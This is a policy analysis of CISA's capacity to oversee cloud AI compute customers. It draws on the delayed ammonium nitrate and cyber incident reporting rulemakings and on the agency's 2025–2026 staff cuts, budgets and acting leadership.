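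| September 2025 | DHS lists the rule as a long-term action, with the date of the next draft "To Be Determined" |

The government's main explanation for the delay is that it could not decide what counts as ammonium nitrate. Many products contain some, including the instant cold packs in first-aid kits. In 2011 DHS proposed to cover sales of at least 25 pounds of any mixture that was at least 30% ammonium nitrate. DHS left out cold packs because including them could have affected more than six million people and organizations.

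After reading the comments, DHS decided that it needed more evidence on which products a terrorist could turn into a bomb. CISA's *Notice of Availability of Redacted Ammonium Nitrate Security Program Technical Assessments Report* (2019) reported that Sandia had detonated much smaller amounts and weaker mixtures than the proposed limits would have covered. Keeping those limits would leave a known gap, but stricter ones would cover more products and many more buyers. CISA asked the public whether to change the limits and what that would cost.

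The tests explain much of the delay between 2012 and 2019 but not the delay since, for which CISA has not published a detailed explanation. The expense to dealers may have contributed, as may the law's instruction not to burden farmers unduly. State rules and the voluntary program already do some of what a federal rule would do, which makes one less urgent.

CISA was also studying the wider problem of restricting access to the many chemicals that people can use to make bombs at home. A rule for only one of them might lead a bomb-maker to use another. CISA's archived web page *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program (ANSP)* describes a 2017 National Academies report on the subject.

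DHS's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) still listed a new draft of CISA's ammonium nitrate rule as planned. But the only CISA rule in DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* is the one on cyber incident reports, which is also late. The budget request for fiscal 2026 cited the delay in the ammonium nitrate rule as one reason for cutting the chemical inspectors. If CISA finished the rule, it would have fewer experienced people to enforce it.

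### From fertilizer to computing power

Most of the steps have a counterpart in the cloud.

| Step | Buying ammonium nitrate | Renting thousands of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Buyer and sales staff apply to DHS | The customer applies before signing a contract, and the provider registers too |
| Screening | Names against the terrorist watchlist | The company, its directors and its owners against sanctions and export-control lists |
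| Number | Valid for five years with any dealer | An approval that works with any provider |
| Check at the sale | The dealer confirms the number and sees photo identification | The provider confirms the approval before switching on the chips |
| Records | Two years from the sale | At least two years after the account closes or was last used, as Commerce proposed |

Under the 2024 Commerce draft, each provider would do its own identity checks and keep most of the results. With a government registration number, a customer would instead go through one check for all providers, and a careless provider could not accept a false name. The government would also have a list of all large customers. But it would have to do the checking, which would be practical for a few hundred large AI developers and much harder for every foreign account.

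The fertilizer plan works partly because somebody has to collect the goods. DHS allowed for orders by telephone or online, but the buyer or an agent would eventually show the dealer photo identification in person. A cloud customer receives a login and may never meet anyone from the provider. A provider could insist on a meeting for a large contract, but the person who came would prove only their own identity.

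A more serious weakness is that DHS proposed to register only individuals, though it asked for comments on registering organizations. If a company wanted to buy fertilizer, the employee who placed the order would need a number, but the company and its owners would not. This makes some sense for a farm or a mine, where the main worry is that a terrorist gets hold of the fertilizer. With AI chips, the worry is usually the organization behind the order. A shell company could hire a purchasing manager with a clean record, who would pass the check and might not know who really owned it.

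Buyers could also send agents whom DHS had not screened. The dealer would look at the agent's identification and confirm that a registered buyer had sent them. The nearest equivalent in the cloud is a reseller or contractor who rents chips for someone else, and an overseer would want to know who the end customer was.

DHS also exempted farmers who hire a company to spread the fertilizer on their fields. Only the company would have to register, since fertilizer already in the soil is unlikely to be made into a bomb. The same exemption would create a large loophole in a compute scheme. Without registering or using the chips itself, a developer could pay a registered contractor to train a model and hand over the finished weights.

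Order splitting is a problem for both ammonium nitrate and cloud compute. The 25-pound limit would apply to each transaction, so a buyer could stay under it by making many small purchases. DHS considered having dealers enter the quantity of each sale above the limit on its website, which might have allowed it to add up those sales but would have left out the smaller ones. A large training run is harder to split, because the chips have to exchange data quickly while they work. A customer could still move a project from one provider to another between stages, and only an agency that received reports from both would see the total.

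A compute provider can cut a customer off after the sale, while a fertilizer dealer can neither see what happens to the fertilizer nor take it back. But a compute customer's plans can also change more easily. A company that rents chips for weather forecasting can start training a language model the next day, or a foreign firm can buy the company halfway through the contract. Under the fertilizer plan, registered buyers would have had to update their details within 30 days, and DHS would have kept checking their names. Those measures would have caught some changes, but they would not reveal a new use or a new owner, so a compute scheme would need further checks during the contract.

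A threshold for AI training would also be harder to manage. CISA still has not set the ammonium nitrate limit that Congress wanted within 90 days, even though the chemical's explosive properties do not change from year to year. The AI threshold would need the regular reviews that Egan and Heim called for.

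## The rulemaking on cyber incident reports since 2022

In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law on March 15, 2022, Congress ordered CISA to write a rule that makes companies report serious cyber incidents. More than four and a half years later, the rule is still under White House review. An overseer of compute customers would similarly have to write a binding rule, collect sensitive reports from private companies, and pursue companies that do not file them.

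### What Congress asked for

The law requires a company to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and to report any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The company must also send CISA any substantial new information until it tells the agency that the incident is over.

Congress was reacting to attacks that spread from one company to many others. The SolarWinds attack had reached thousands of organizations through one tampered update. In 2021, criminals spread ransomware to Kaseya's customers through the company's software, which manages other organizations' computers. Dozens of federal rules already required reports of some incidents, but no agency received reports from all the critical infrastructure sectors.

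Congress left CISA to decide which companies had to report, which incidents counted, and what the reports had to contain. It gave the agency two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it.

### Who would have to report

CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), takes up 133 pages of the Federal Register. It defines a "covered entity" as an organization in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that either exceeds the federal size standard for a small business or meets a criterion for its industry.

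CISA wrote 16 sets of these industry criteria, many with their own thresholds. The rule would cover hospitals with at least 100 beds, local governments with at least 50,000 residents, and water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. For school districts, CISA considered a threshold of 2,500 students but settled on 1,000. The Department of Education had found that districts between those two sizes accounted for about 30% of the school incidents CISA heard about in 2023. Another criterion covered chemical plants regulated under CFATS, although that program had lapsed eight months earlier.

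A covered entity would have to report an incident that had any of these effects:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its business
- unauthorized access to its systems or data through a compromised cloud company, another outside provider or a supplier.

The incident must actually have had one of these effects, so a blocked phishing email would not count. But a company would have to report a break-in through its cloud provider even if the intruder did no further damage.

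### How the proposal treats cloud companies

The proposal has no criterion for cloud companies as such. CISA considered covering every cloud or managed service provider that uses open-source software, but decided against it and asked for comments. (A managed service provider runs computer systems for other organizations.)

The rule would cover most large compute providers because of their size. Many would also qualify because they knowingly sell information technology to the federal government. A small company that rents chips only to private AI developers could meet neither criterion, though the rule might still cover it if it sells software with special access to computers or networks.

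Under the proposal, a cloud provider would not have to report an incident just because attackers had used its service to harm a customer. The customer would have to report it if covered by the rule. The provider would have to report only if it was a covered entity and had suffered a substantial incident of its own. That could happen without a direct attack on the provider's systems, if so many customers were affected that the provider's business was seriously disrupted.

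Suppose hackers use a flaw in a cloud service to copy the weights of a customer's AI model. A large American developer would probably have to report the theft within 72 hours. A foreign developer might not have to. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether the rule applies to companies outside the United States. If neither the developer nor the cloud provider had to report the theft, CISA might never learn of it.

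Incident reports would also reveal little about a provider's customers. CIRCIA does not override the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what cloud companies may disclose. CISA would delete personal information unless it was directly related to a threat or needed to contact the company. Renting chips through a shell company is not a cyber incident, so no provider would have to report it under this rule.

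### The estimated number of reports and their cost

CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 entities, which would file 210,525 reports by 2033. It put the total cost from 2023 to 2033 at $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion.

That is about two reports for every three covered entities over the whole period, so many companies would never file one. The cost to industry would average about $4,400 per entity. The largest expense is reading and understanding the rule, followed by preserving evidence and then filing the report. A company that reports an incident would have to keep the relevant logs, malicious files, messages from the attackers and payment records for at least two years after its last report.

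The government's share of the cost averages about $110 million a year, or $5,700 per report. This pays for the staff and technology to receive, analyze and share the reports.

Under customer verification, a few providers would file reports regularly, and each would have a strong reason to learn the rule well. The government would save on explaining the rule to hundreds of thousands of companies, but it might spend more on each report, because finding out who owns a foreign company can take much longer than recording the details of an attack.

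### Enforcement, step by step

CIRCIA does not let CISA fine a company for failing to report. The proposal sets out this process instead:

1. Request. CISA asks the company for information if it has reason to believe that the company failed to report an incident or filed an inadequate report. The evidence can come from news coverage or from anything the government knows. The company cannot appeal the request.

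2. Subpoena. If CISA has not received an adequate answer after 72 hours, its director can issue a subpoena. The director cannot delegate this decision. The company has seven days to appeal, but the appeal also goes to the director.

3. Referral to the Attorney General. If the company does not comply with the subpoena, the director can ask the Attorney General to take it to court.

4. Court. A federal district court can order the company to comply and punish a refusal as contempt of court.

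Before using these powers, CISA must consider how hard it was to tell that a reportable incident had occurred and how familiar the company was with the reporting rules. State and local governments would have to report incidents, but CISA could not use these powers against them.

CISA would also have to tell the DHS official in charge of suspensions and debarments about any violation that might justify barring the company from federal contracts. The threat of a ban would matter a great deal to Amazon or Microsoft, but little to a provider with no government customers. Anyone who knowingly lied in a report could face criminal penalties under the general federal law on false statements.

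A company has a good reason to answer CISA's first request, because its answer gets the same legal protections as an ordinary report. Material it hands over under a subpoena does not get those protections, and CISA can pass that material to prosecutors or regulators if it may show grounds for a case.

The process depends on CISA learning about the incident in some other way. It often can after a cyberattack, because websites go down, customers complain, or criminals publish the stolen files. A training run on rented chips usually leaves no public trace, so if a provider did not report a customer, CISA would probably have no reason to send a request. The incident rule's enforcement process does not include inspections. An overseer of compute providers would therefore need the power to inspect or audit them, as CISA could inspect chemical plants under CFATS.

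### Limits on using the reports

CIRCIA protects companies from some consequences of reporting. Federal, state, local and tribal agencies may not use information obtained solely from a report to regulate the company that filed it, unless the agency lets companies meet its own reporting requirement by reporting to CISA. Agencies may still draw on reports when writing new cybersecurity rules.

Reports are also exempt from public-records laws, and a company does not lose legal privilege by filing one. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report or use the report as evidence in court. These protections do not cover the underlying facts. If a hospital's own emails show that it ignored a warning, a patient's lawyer can still ask for them.

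The government may use reports for cybersecurity, to respond to threats of death or serious injury or economic harm, to protect children, and to prosecute certain crimes, such as espionage and the theft of trade secrets. These permitted uses do not include enforcing export controls.

These protections partly answer the concern that companies will stop being candid with CISA once it can compel them to report. But Congress could only partly copy the protections for customer verification, because an incident report is mainly about the company that files it, whereas a training report would be about the provider's customer. A new law could let the government use the report against the customer and forbid regulators to use it against the provider in unrelated matters. But it could not stop the overseer from using the reports to check the provider's own compliance, since that is the overseer's job.

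### From the law to White House review

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 15, 2022 | CIRCIA becomes law |
| March 15, 2024 | Deadline for the proposal |
| April 4, 2024 | CISA publishes the proposal |
| July 3, 2024 | The comment period closes, a month later than first planned |
| October 2025 | CISA misses the deadline for the final rule; the new target is May 2026 |
| February 13, 2026 | CISA announces town hall meetings, which a lapse in DHS funding then delays |
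| June 2026 | CISA holds the town halls |
| July 3, 2026 | The government's regulatory agenda gives September as the new target |
| October 1, 2026 | The draft final rule goes to the White House for review |

The White House review can take up to 90 days, until December 30, 2026. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the White House has often cleared final rules within a few weeks. But Mascellino reported that this rule was still pending on November 10, and it does not appear to have been published since.

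The draft is not public, so its treatment of cloud companies is unknown. CISA may have added a criterion for them, kept the 2024 approach, or narrowed the definition to cover fewer of them. Fein and colleagues, who advise companies on cybersecurity law, wrote in September that they did not expect the requirements to change substantially.

### The objections and CISA's replies

Companies and other groups sent CISA hundreds of comments on the proposal. Many repeated their complaints at the town halls two years later.

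The most common complaint was about scope. Many speakers wanted CISA to drop the size criterion, which covers a large company in any of the 16 sectors whether or not it does anything critical. CISA officials asked for specific wording and objective criteria they could use, but did not promise to narrow the definition.

Speakers also warned that CISA would receive too many reports of little value. Companies would have to report an incident even if it affected only an unimportant system, as long as the effect on the company was serious enough. CISA had defended this in the proposal, arguing that companies would otherwise have to decide in advance which of their systems were critical. At the town halls, it again asked for better wording.

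CISA estimates that it will receive 210,525 reports by 2033. If reporting had started in 2026, that would be about 26,000 a year, or 72 a day. A well-staffed office with good software could manage that, but CISA would have to pick out the few urgent reports quickly.

Duplicate reporting may be the hardest problem to solve. When CISA published the proposal, more than three dozen federal requirements to report cyber incidents already existed, and every state had its own data breach law. A single attack on a power or water company can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. In October 2026 the government was close to finishing another rule, which would give federal contractors 72 hours to report certain breaches, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling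 sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026).

Congress had anticipated this problem in CIRCIA, which exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it must give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, and that agency has agreed to share it with CISA. But the proposal did not name any existing requirement that would qualify. *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, criticized CISA for greatly expanding federal reporting without harmonizing it with existing duties.

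CISA accepted overlap with other regulators' reporting rules because it did not want to rely on agencies that might not put security first, or might not ask for the information it needed. It included banks, for example, even though most already report incidents to their own regulators. At the town halls it promised to work with other agencies to avoid unnecessary burdens, but did not commit to loosening its test for similar reports. In September 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

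Other speakers thought 72 hours was too short for such a detailed report. CISA replied that companies could send what they knew and add the rest later. Some also worried about hackers breaking into CISA's collection of reports, which could describe companies' defenses and unfixed flaws. CISA acknowledged the risk and invited suggestions on how to collect less information. An overseer of compute customers would face the same problem with its training reports.

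### How much of the delay is CISA's fault?

Congress allowed three and a half years for the whole rulemaking, and CISA published the proposal only about three weeks late. The serious delay began in October 2025, when the final rule was due, and had lasted about 14 months by December 2026.

Some of the causes were outside CISA's control. Congress asked for one rule to cover hospitals, pipelines, banks, schools and software companies, and left every other agency's reporting requirements in force. CISA can negotiate with those agencies but cannot make them change their rules. Trump also took office in January 2025, six months after the comment period closed, and on his first day he ordered a pause on unfinished rules so that his appointees could review them, as new administrations usually do.

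Shutdowns explain only part of the delay. The administration had already moved its target to May 2026 when the government-wide shutdown began on October 1, 2025, only days before the deadline. The lapse in DHS funding in 2026 did delay the town halls, as SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) notes, and it probably accounts for a few months, including much of the slip from May to September.

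CISA's own choices also contributed. Congress told it to consider how much harm an attack on a company could do, how likely that was, and whether an attack could disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA could have covered fewer companies under those instructions. But it combined a general size test with 16 sets of industry criteria, which brought in more than 300,000 entities and gave almost every large industry a reason to object.

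The agency could also have settled the duplication problem for at least a few industries before publishing the proposal. For example, it might have reached a draft agreement with the banking regulators, whose rules it had already studied. Companies would then have had something specific to comment on.

The town halls are harder to judge. In June 2026, nearly two years after the comment period had closed, CISA was still asking for basic wording on who should report and what counted as an incident. This suggests it had not settled the main questions. It may also mean that new leaders wanted to reopen choices made under Biden, which would be a political cause rather than a failure by CISA's staff. The agency was also losing many of its employees during this period, mostly because of the administration's decisions. On this evidence, CISA made the task larger than it had to be, but the change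 of administration and the funding lapse probably account for much of the delay after the deadline.

### Is Commerce any faster?

Other rules on security show whether this pace is unusual.

| Rule | When work was ordered | First published draft or rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident reports (CISA) | March 2022 | Draft after 25 months | Final draft under White House review |
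| Foreign cloud customers (Commerce) | January 2021 | Draft after 36 months | No final rule |
| Chemical plant security (CISA's predecessor) | October 2006 | Binding rule after 6 months | Lapsed in 2023 |
| Ammonium nitrate sales (DHS, later CISA) | December 2007 | Draft after 44 months | No final rule |

Commerce was slower than CISA, even though Commerce estimated that its cloud rule would affect at most 1,837 companies. Trump's order of January 2021 gave Commerce 180 days to publish a draft, and it published one about two and a half years after that deadline. CISA took 30 months to get from its draft to a final version for the White House, while Commerce does not appear to have produced a final version in the 34 months since its own draft.

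The comparison is not quite fair to Commerce, which was acting on an order the president issued the day before he left office. CISA had a law with a deadline and more settled political support. Still, the two cases make it hard to argue that delay is unique to CISA or that moving the job to Commerce would by itself speed it up.

Commerce has also worked quickly at times. It published its draft on AI training reports in January 2024, only three months after Biden asked for it, though it could add this to an already well-advanced cloud rule. In November 2026 it issued its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. Export-control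 rules are generally exempt from the requirement to publish a proposal first, and the administration evidently wanted this one quickly.

CISA's predecessor wrote the chemical security rule under similar conditions. In 2006 Congress ordered DHS to issue an interim final rule within six months, and the department did so in April 2007. The predecessor was therefore able to write a complicated rule in half a year when the law allowed it, though the department then took years to review the plants' security plans and inspect the plants.

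### What this suggests for a customer verification rule

CISA would need a new law before it could collect the identities of cloud customers, since neither CIRCIA nor its other powers allow it. If Congress passed one in early 2027 and CISA wrote the resulting rule at the same pace as the incident rule, a final draft would reach the White House around mid-2031.

A fixed threshold would be badly out of date by then. At the growth rate that Egan and Heim cited, the largest training runs would use about 20 to 500 times as much computing power as they did when the law passed. A threshold meant for a few leading developers could cover many ordinary companies, and CISA would have to start revising the rule while still writing it.

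A narrower rule would probably go faster. Far fewer companies can rent out thousands of advanced chips in one place than CIRCIA covers, and a high threshold might limit the duty to a few dozen providers. CISA could meet each of them in person. The rule would need one main threshold instead of separate ones for schools, hospitals and water systems, and providers already measure chip use for billing. CISA would also have fewer existing requirements to work around, although it would have to coordinate its rule with Commerce's new export-control rule, which already requires some data centers to investigate their customers.

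Having few companies to regulate does not guarantee a quick rule, however, as Commerce's cloud draft shows. The ammonium nitrate rule concerns a single chemical, yet it stalled for years over which mixtures and quantities to cover. A compute rule could also stall over what counts as a large training run, whether to count running finished models, or how far to trace a customer's owners. The providers include some of the world's richest companies, and a few dozen companies with a lot at stake can lobby as effectively as thousands with little at stake.

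Congress could reduce these risks by settling the main choices in the law itself. It could name the type of provider covered, set an initial threshold and list the information required, leaving CISA to update the threshold by a simpler process. It could also order an interim final rule, as it did for chemical plants. CISA could then plausibly have a rule in force within a year or two. However, it would have less time to hear from providers before the duty began, and any mistake in the first version would affect them until CISA corrected it.

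A deadline alone would probably not be enough to get a rule issued on time. Congress set deadlines for both the cyber incident reporting rule and the ammonium nitrate rule, and the government missed them.

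## Staff, money and leadership since January 2025

CISA has shrunk from nearly 3,400 employees to roughly 2,200 under the second Trump administration, according to Rep. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, in Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026). The agency has had no permanent director since January 2025, and it is now trying to hire several hundred people. A customer verification office would have to compete for hires with the jobs CISA already needs to fill.

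### Three ways to count the staff

Reports about CISA's size often seem to contradict each other because they count different things. Funded positions are jobs the budget pays for, including vacant ones. A full-time equivalent is one full-time job worked for a year, so two people who each work half the year count as one. The number of employees is how many people work at the agency.

The president has sent Congress two budget requests for CISA since the cuts began, one for fiscal year 2026 and one for fiscal year 2027. Each fiscal year begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2026 began on October 1, 2025.

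| Measure | Before the cuts | Fiscal 2026 request | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded positions | 3,732 | 2,649 | 2,865 |
| Full-time equivalents | 3,292 | 2,324 | 2,528 |

The number of positions for 2026 comes from Federal News Network, and the number of full-time equivalents comes from Defense One's *2026 budget proposal would axe one-third of CISA workforce*. On either measure, the White House asked for a cut of about 29%. The number of employees has fallen further, by about 35%, and most of the departures came before Congress had voted on the proposed cuts.

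The 2027 budget request would cut 867 of CISA's positions, leaving 2,865, according to figures that AFCEA, an association for defense communications and electronics, took from the budget documents. The request again starts from 3,732 positions, about 1,500 more than the number of people CISA now employs. The cut would therefore remove only empty jobs, and CISA could still add about 650 people. The limit on full-time equivalents is tighter and would let it add only about 330.

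### How people left

In April 2025 a source said CISA planned to remove about 1,300 people, including about half its full-time staff and 40% of its contractors, according to *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025). Officials were still working out the details, and the figures are inconsistent, because half the full-time staff would have been about 1,700 people. But the total was a fair guide to what followed, since *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025) reported that about 1,000 employees had left by early June.

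Many CISA employees took a buyout under the government's deferred resignation program, which paid their salaries until the end of the fiscal year if they agreed to quit. DHS also offered early retirement. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting project, led a round of dismissals that included probationary employees, who are usually recent hires with little job protection. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that some of them worked on CISA's red teams, which simulate attacks to find weaknesses before real hackers do.

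In the autumn of 2025, DHS moved some CISA employees to immigration enforcement agencies. During the government shutdown, it also sent layoff notices to others, including staff who handled relations with companies. The bill that ended the shutdown in November required agencies to cancel the layoffs made during it.

The staff who took CISA's buyouts and early retirements were mostly experienced, and those it dismissed were new.

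### The units the administration wanted to shrink

The 2026 budget request gives the most detailed breakdown by division, but it shows where the administration wanted fewer jobs, not necessarily where people left.

| Division | Positions before | Positions requested | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | 343 | 325 | 5% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,267 | 1,063 | 16% |
| Emergency communications | 104 | 80 | 23% |
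| Mission support | 788 | 570 | 28% |
| Integrated operations (includes regional staff) | 827 | 500 | 40% |
| Risk management | 179 | 58 | 68% |
| Stakeholder engagement | 200 | 53 | 74% |

The two divisions at the bottom of the table do the work closest to customer verification. The stakeholder engagement staff manage CISA's relations with companies and foreign partners. The request would have closed the offices that manage the industry councils, outreach and engagement abroad. Risk management analysts study dangers that cross industries, such as many hospitals and banks depending on one supplier. An overseer would need the engagement staff to deal with compute providers and the analysts to work out which customers matter.

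In the budget documents, the administration justified the cuts by saying that the remaining staff would concentrate on supporting the agencies that lead each infrastructure sector. MeriTalk reported that the budget request would also have taken $14 million from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative.

The cybersecurity division would have lost a smaller share, mostly through jobs that were already vacant or whose holders were leaving. This breakdown does not separately list the staff who write the incident-reporting rule, so their losses are harder to trace.

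### What Congress did with the two requests

For fiscal 2026, the president asked for $495 million less for CISA than the year before, with most of the cut coming from the account that pays for daily operations. In June 2025 a House subcommittee approved a cut of 4.6% instead of the 16% the administration wanted, according to MeriTalk. But Congress did not pass a full-year budget for DHS before the department's funding ran out in February 2026, and it is unclear how much of the requested cut survived in the final law.

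The 2027 budget request, published in April 2026, led to three different figures for the proposed cut to CISA's budget. Most coverage used $707 million, including CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA*. A second budget document gave $361 million, and Cybersecurity Dive reported $386 million.

The largest figure covers the programs the White House wanted to end or shrink. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) puts the net cut at about $360 million after internal transfers and other adjustments. The request would also give CISA some research that the DHS office responsible for countering weapons of mass destruction used to do, and money for work like this offsets part of the cut.

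SC Media's *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump’s fiscal 2027 budget* suggests that the two figures may also start from different baselines, because DHS's 2026 budget was still uncertain. That probably explains the small gap between the net cuts of $361 million and $386 million. The larger cut would leave CISA with $2.49 billion in 2027, about 13% less than before.

The request would end CISA's work on election security and chemical plants, reduce the number of its security advisers around the country, and cut training for infrastructure operators.

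Neither chamber has passed a 2027 budget for DHS. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version on June 11 by 34 votes to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act*, 2026). House Appropriations Committee Democrats (2026) calculated that the draft would cut CISA by more than $250 million. In its summary, the Republican-led committee emphasized that the bill would move $100 million from earlier budgets to sustain the agency's core work, which is compatible with an overall cut. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its bill on November 12.

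The stopgap bill funding DHS expires on December 11, 2026. The December 8 draft would extend that funding to March 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. Maggie Hassan, who is in line to replace Rand Paul as chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, wants to "reverse these cuts", as Starks (2026) reported in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*. Her chairmanship would remove one obstacle to a law on compute providers, although Paul could still slow bills from the minority. Congress can fund staff more easily than it can make an unwilling administration hire them.

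### The 2026 funding lapse

DHS's annual funding lapsed on February 14, 2026, because Democrats would not fund immigration enforcement without changes to how it works. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Releases $65 Billion Homeland Security Bill* (2026) calls the lapse a record. Its end date is less certain. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reports that the president signed the last 2026 funding bill for DHS around May 18, which would mean the lapse lasted about three months.

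Without funding, an agency can generally keep at work only staff who are needed to protect life and property or whose work has other funding. CISA planned to keep about 890 employees, a little over a third of its staff, at work during the shutdown and send the rest home. It may have called others back as the weeks passed. Some DHS employees worked without pay for weeks.

CISA could still respond to emergencies, but it had to put off slower work, such as the town halls on the incident rule. Customer verification is mostly slower work, and an overseer that lost two-thirds of its staff for three months could not review providers' reports in time.

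Congress could protect the office by funding it through fees on providers or by classifying its work as essential. Otherwise the office, like CISA, could lose funding in disputes over other parts of DHS, whose annual budget also covers Immigration and Customs Enforcement. CISA lost its funding in February over a dispute unrelated to cybersecurity. A similar office at Commerce would have stayed open during that lapse, which affected only DHS.

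### Acting directors and a stalled nomination

Jen Easterly left as director when Trump took office. Bridget Bean, a senior CISA official, then ran the agency until May 2025, followed by Madhu Gottumukkala, its new deputy director. Nick Andersen, who had led the cybersecurity division, took over as acting director in February 2026.

Trump nominated Sean Plankey for the permanent job in March 2025, but several senators held up his confirmation to win concessions on other matters. Plankey withdrew in April 2026. In June, Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin said a likely replacement had met the president, but by November Trump had not nominated anyone else (Starks, 2026, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, thinks White House staff do not want to mention CISA to the president.

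Andersen still led the agency in early November, but federal law generally limits an acting director to 210 days. The count can start again when a nominee withdraws, so his time appears to have run out in November. The administration was looking for a way to keep him, possibly with the title "senior official performing the duties of" the director.

His title could matter in court. Under the proposed incident rule, for example, only the director can issue a subpoena to a company that fails to report. The company could argue that the person who signed the subpoena lacked the authority to issue it. A law on customer verification that gave the director similar powers would be open to the same challenge whenever the post was vacant.

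Andersen is well regarded. The Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee would support his nomination, and its senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, credits him with bringing stability after "a year of chaos and incompetent leadership". John Zangardi, a former DHS chief information officer, says morale has improved. But Montgomery argues that a Senate-confirmed director would have more influence in disputes with other agencies. That influence would matter for customer verification, because CISA would need cooperation from Commerce and Treasury, whose secretaries sit in the Cabinet.

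CISA also lacks permanent leaders in many posts below the top. In spring 2025 nearly all its operational divisions and at least half its regional offices lacked a permanent leader. A year later, five of the ten regional directors were still acting. In June 2026 the head of infrastructure security moved to the White House cyber office, which set off another round of temporary assignments, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*.

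### Hiring again

The administration changed course on staffing in 2026, while its budget request for further cuts was still before Congress. In March, Andersen signaled that he wanted to fill about 300 critical jobs. On June 3, Mullin told a House committee that CISA probably needed around 2,800 people, and later that month he promised to refill about 600 jobs, which matches the gap between that figure and the agency's staff of 2,200. He also said CISA was "about half-staffed", but it had nearly 80% of the people he wanted.

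Mullin's target also fits poorly with the president's 2027 budget request. The request would fund enough positions at CISA for 2,800 people, but its limit of 2,528 full-time equivalents is too low for all of them to work a full year.

In September 2026 Andersen said that about 250 people had passed screening and were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). Some accounts called them new employees, but *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) more accurately described them as prospective hires.

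The number who have started work is not publicly known. At a hearing on November 18, Walkinshaw asked Mullin how many fully onboarded employees CISA had, and Mullin could not give a number. Walkinshaw's figure of 2,200 suggests that few had arrived, but it is rounded and may be out of date. Even if all 250 start and nobody else leaves, CISA will be about 350 people short of Mullin's target.

Andersen's priorities are the operations, cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications divisions, along with regional staff, but not stakeholder engagement or risk management. He also prefers generalists to advisers who know one industry, because he needs people who can "pivot from day to day" (Geller 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). Generalists suit a small agency that handles one emergency after another,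 but customer verification needs specialists in company ownership and AI training who would spend years on the same group of providers.

Recruiting may also be difficult. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told Bhakta that the government's treatment of its employees since 2025 will put off qualified candidates.

### The administration's case for a smaller agency

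Trump's dispute with CISA began in 2020, when its first director, Chris Krebs, publicly rejected claims that the presidential election had been stolen. Trump fired him that November and ordered an investigation of him in April 2025. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that when the president hears the agency's name, he thinks of Krebs instead of power grids or water systems.

Republicans also object to CISA's contacts with social media companies about false claims online. Kristi Noem, Mullin's predecessor, compared the agency to a "ministry of truth". SecurityWeek's *White House Seeks to Slash CISA Funding by $707 Million* reports that the White House promised to end "weaponization and waste" in its 2027 budget request.

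This grievance explains the hostility better than it explains the size of the cuts. The election security program had only 14 positions and about $40 million. Ending it accounts for roughly 1% of the positions and 8% of the money that the administration wanted to cut in 2026.

The broader argument is that CISA should focus on defending federal networks and helping infrastructure operators protect themselves. The administration wanted states to take over some physical security work, and companies to use free training materials instead of CISA's courses. An agency with fewer tasks might do them better, and some experts told Axios that CISA's record on protecting infrastructure was doubtful even before the cuts. On this view, customer verification would be a distraction, since most of that work has little to do with securing networks.

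### What the evidence shows about performance

Critics argue that CISA has lost experience it cannot quickly replace. Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to Andersen that states and industry had reported disrupted services, in a letter his office published on June 16 (*Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts*, 2026). He called about 200 planned job offers insufficient and suspected that the administration was punishing the agency for its election work in 2020.

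Warner also asked for figures that could test his claims: how many requests for help CISA had received from state and local authorities in each region and year since January 2023, how many it had fulfilled, and how long it took to respond. He asked, too, whether CISA had assessed what it could no longer do. In August, five House Democrats asked GAO to study the cuts because Congress did not know enough about them, as Geller (2026) reported in *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*.

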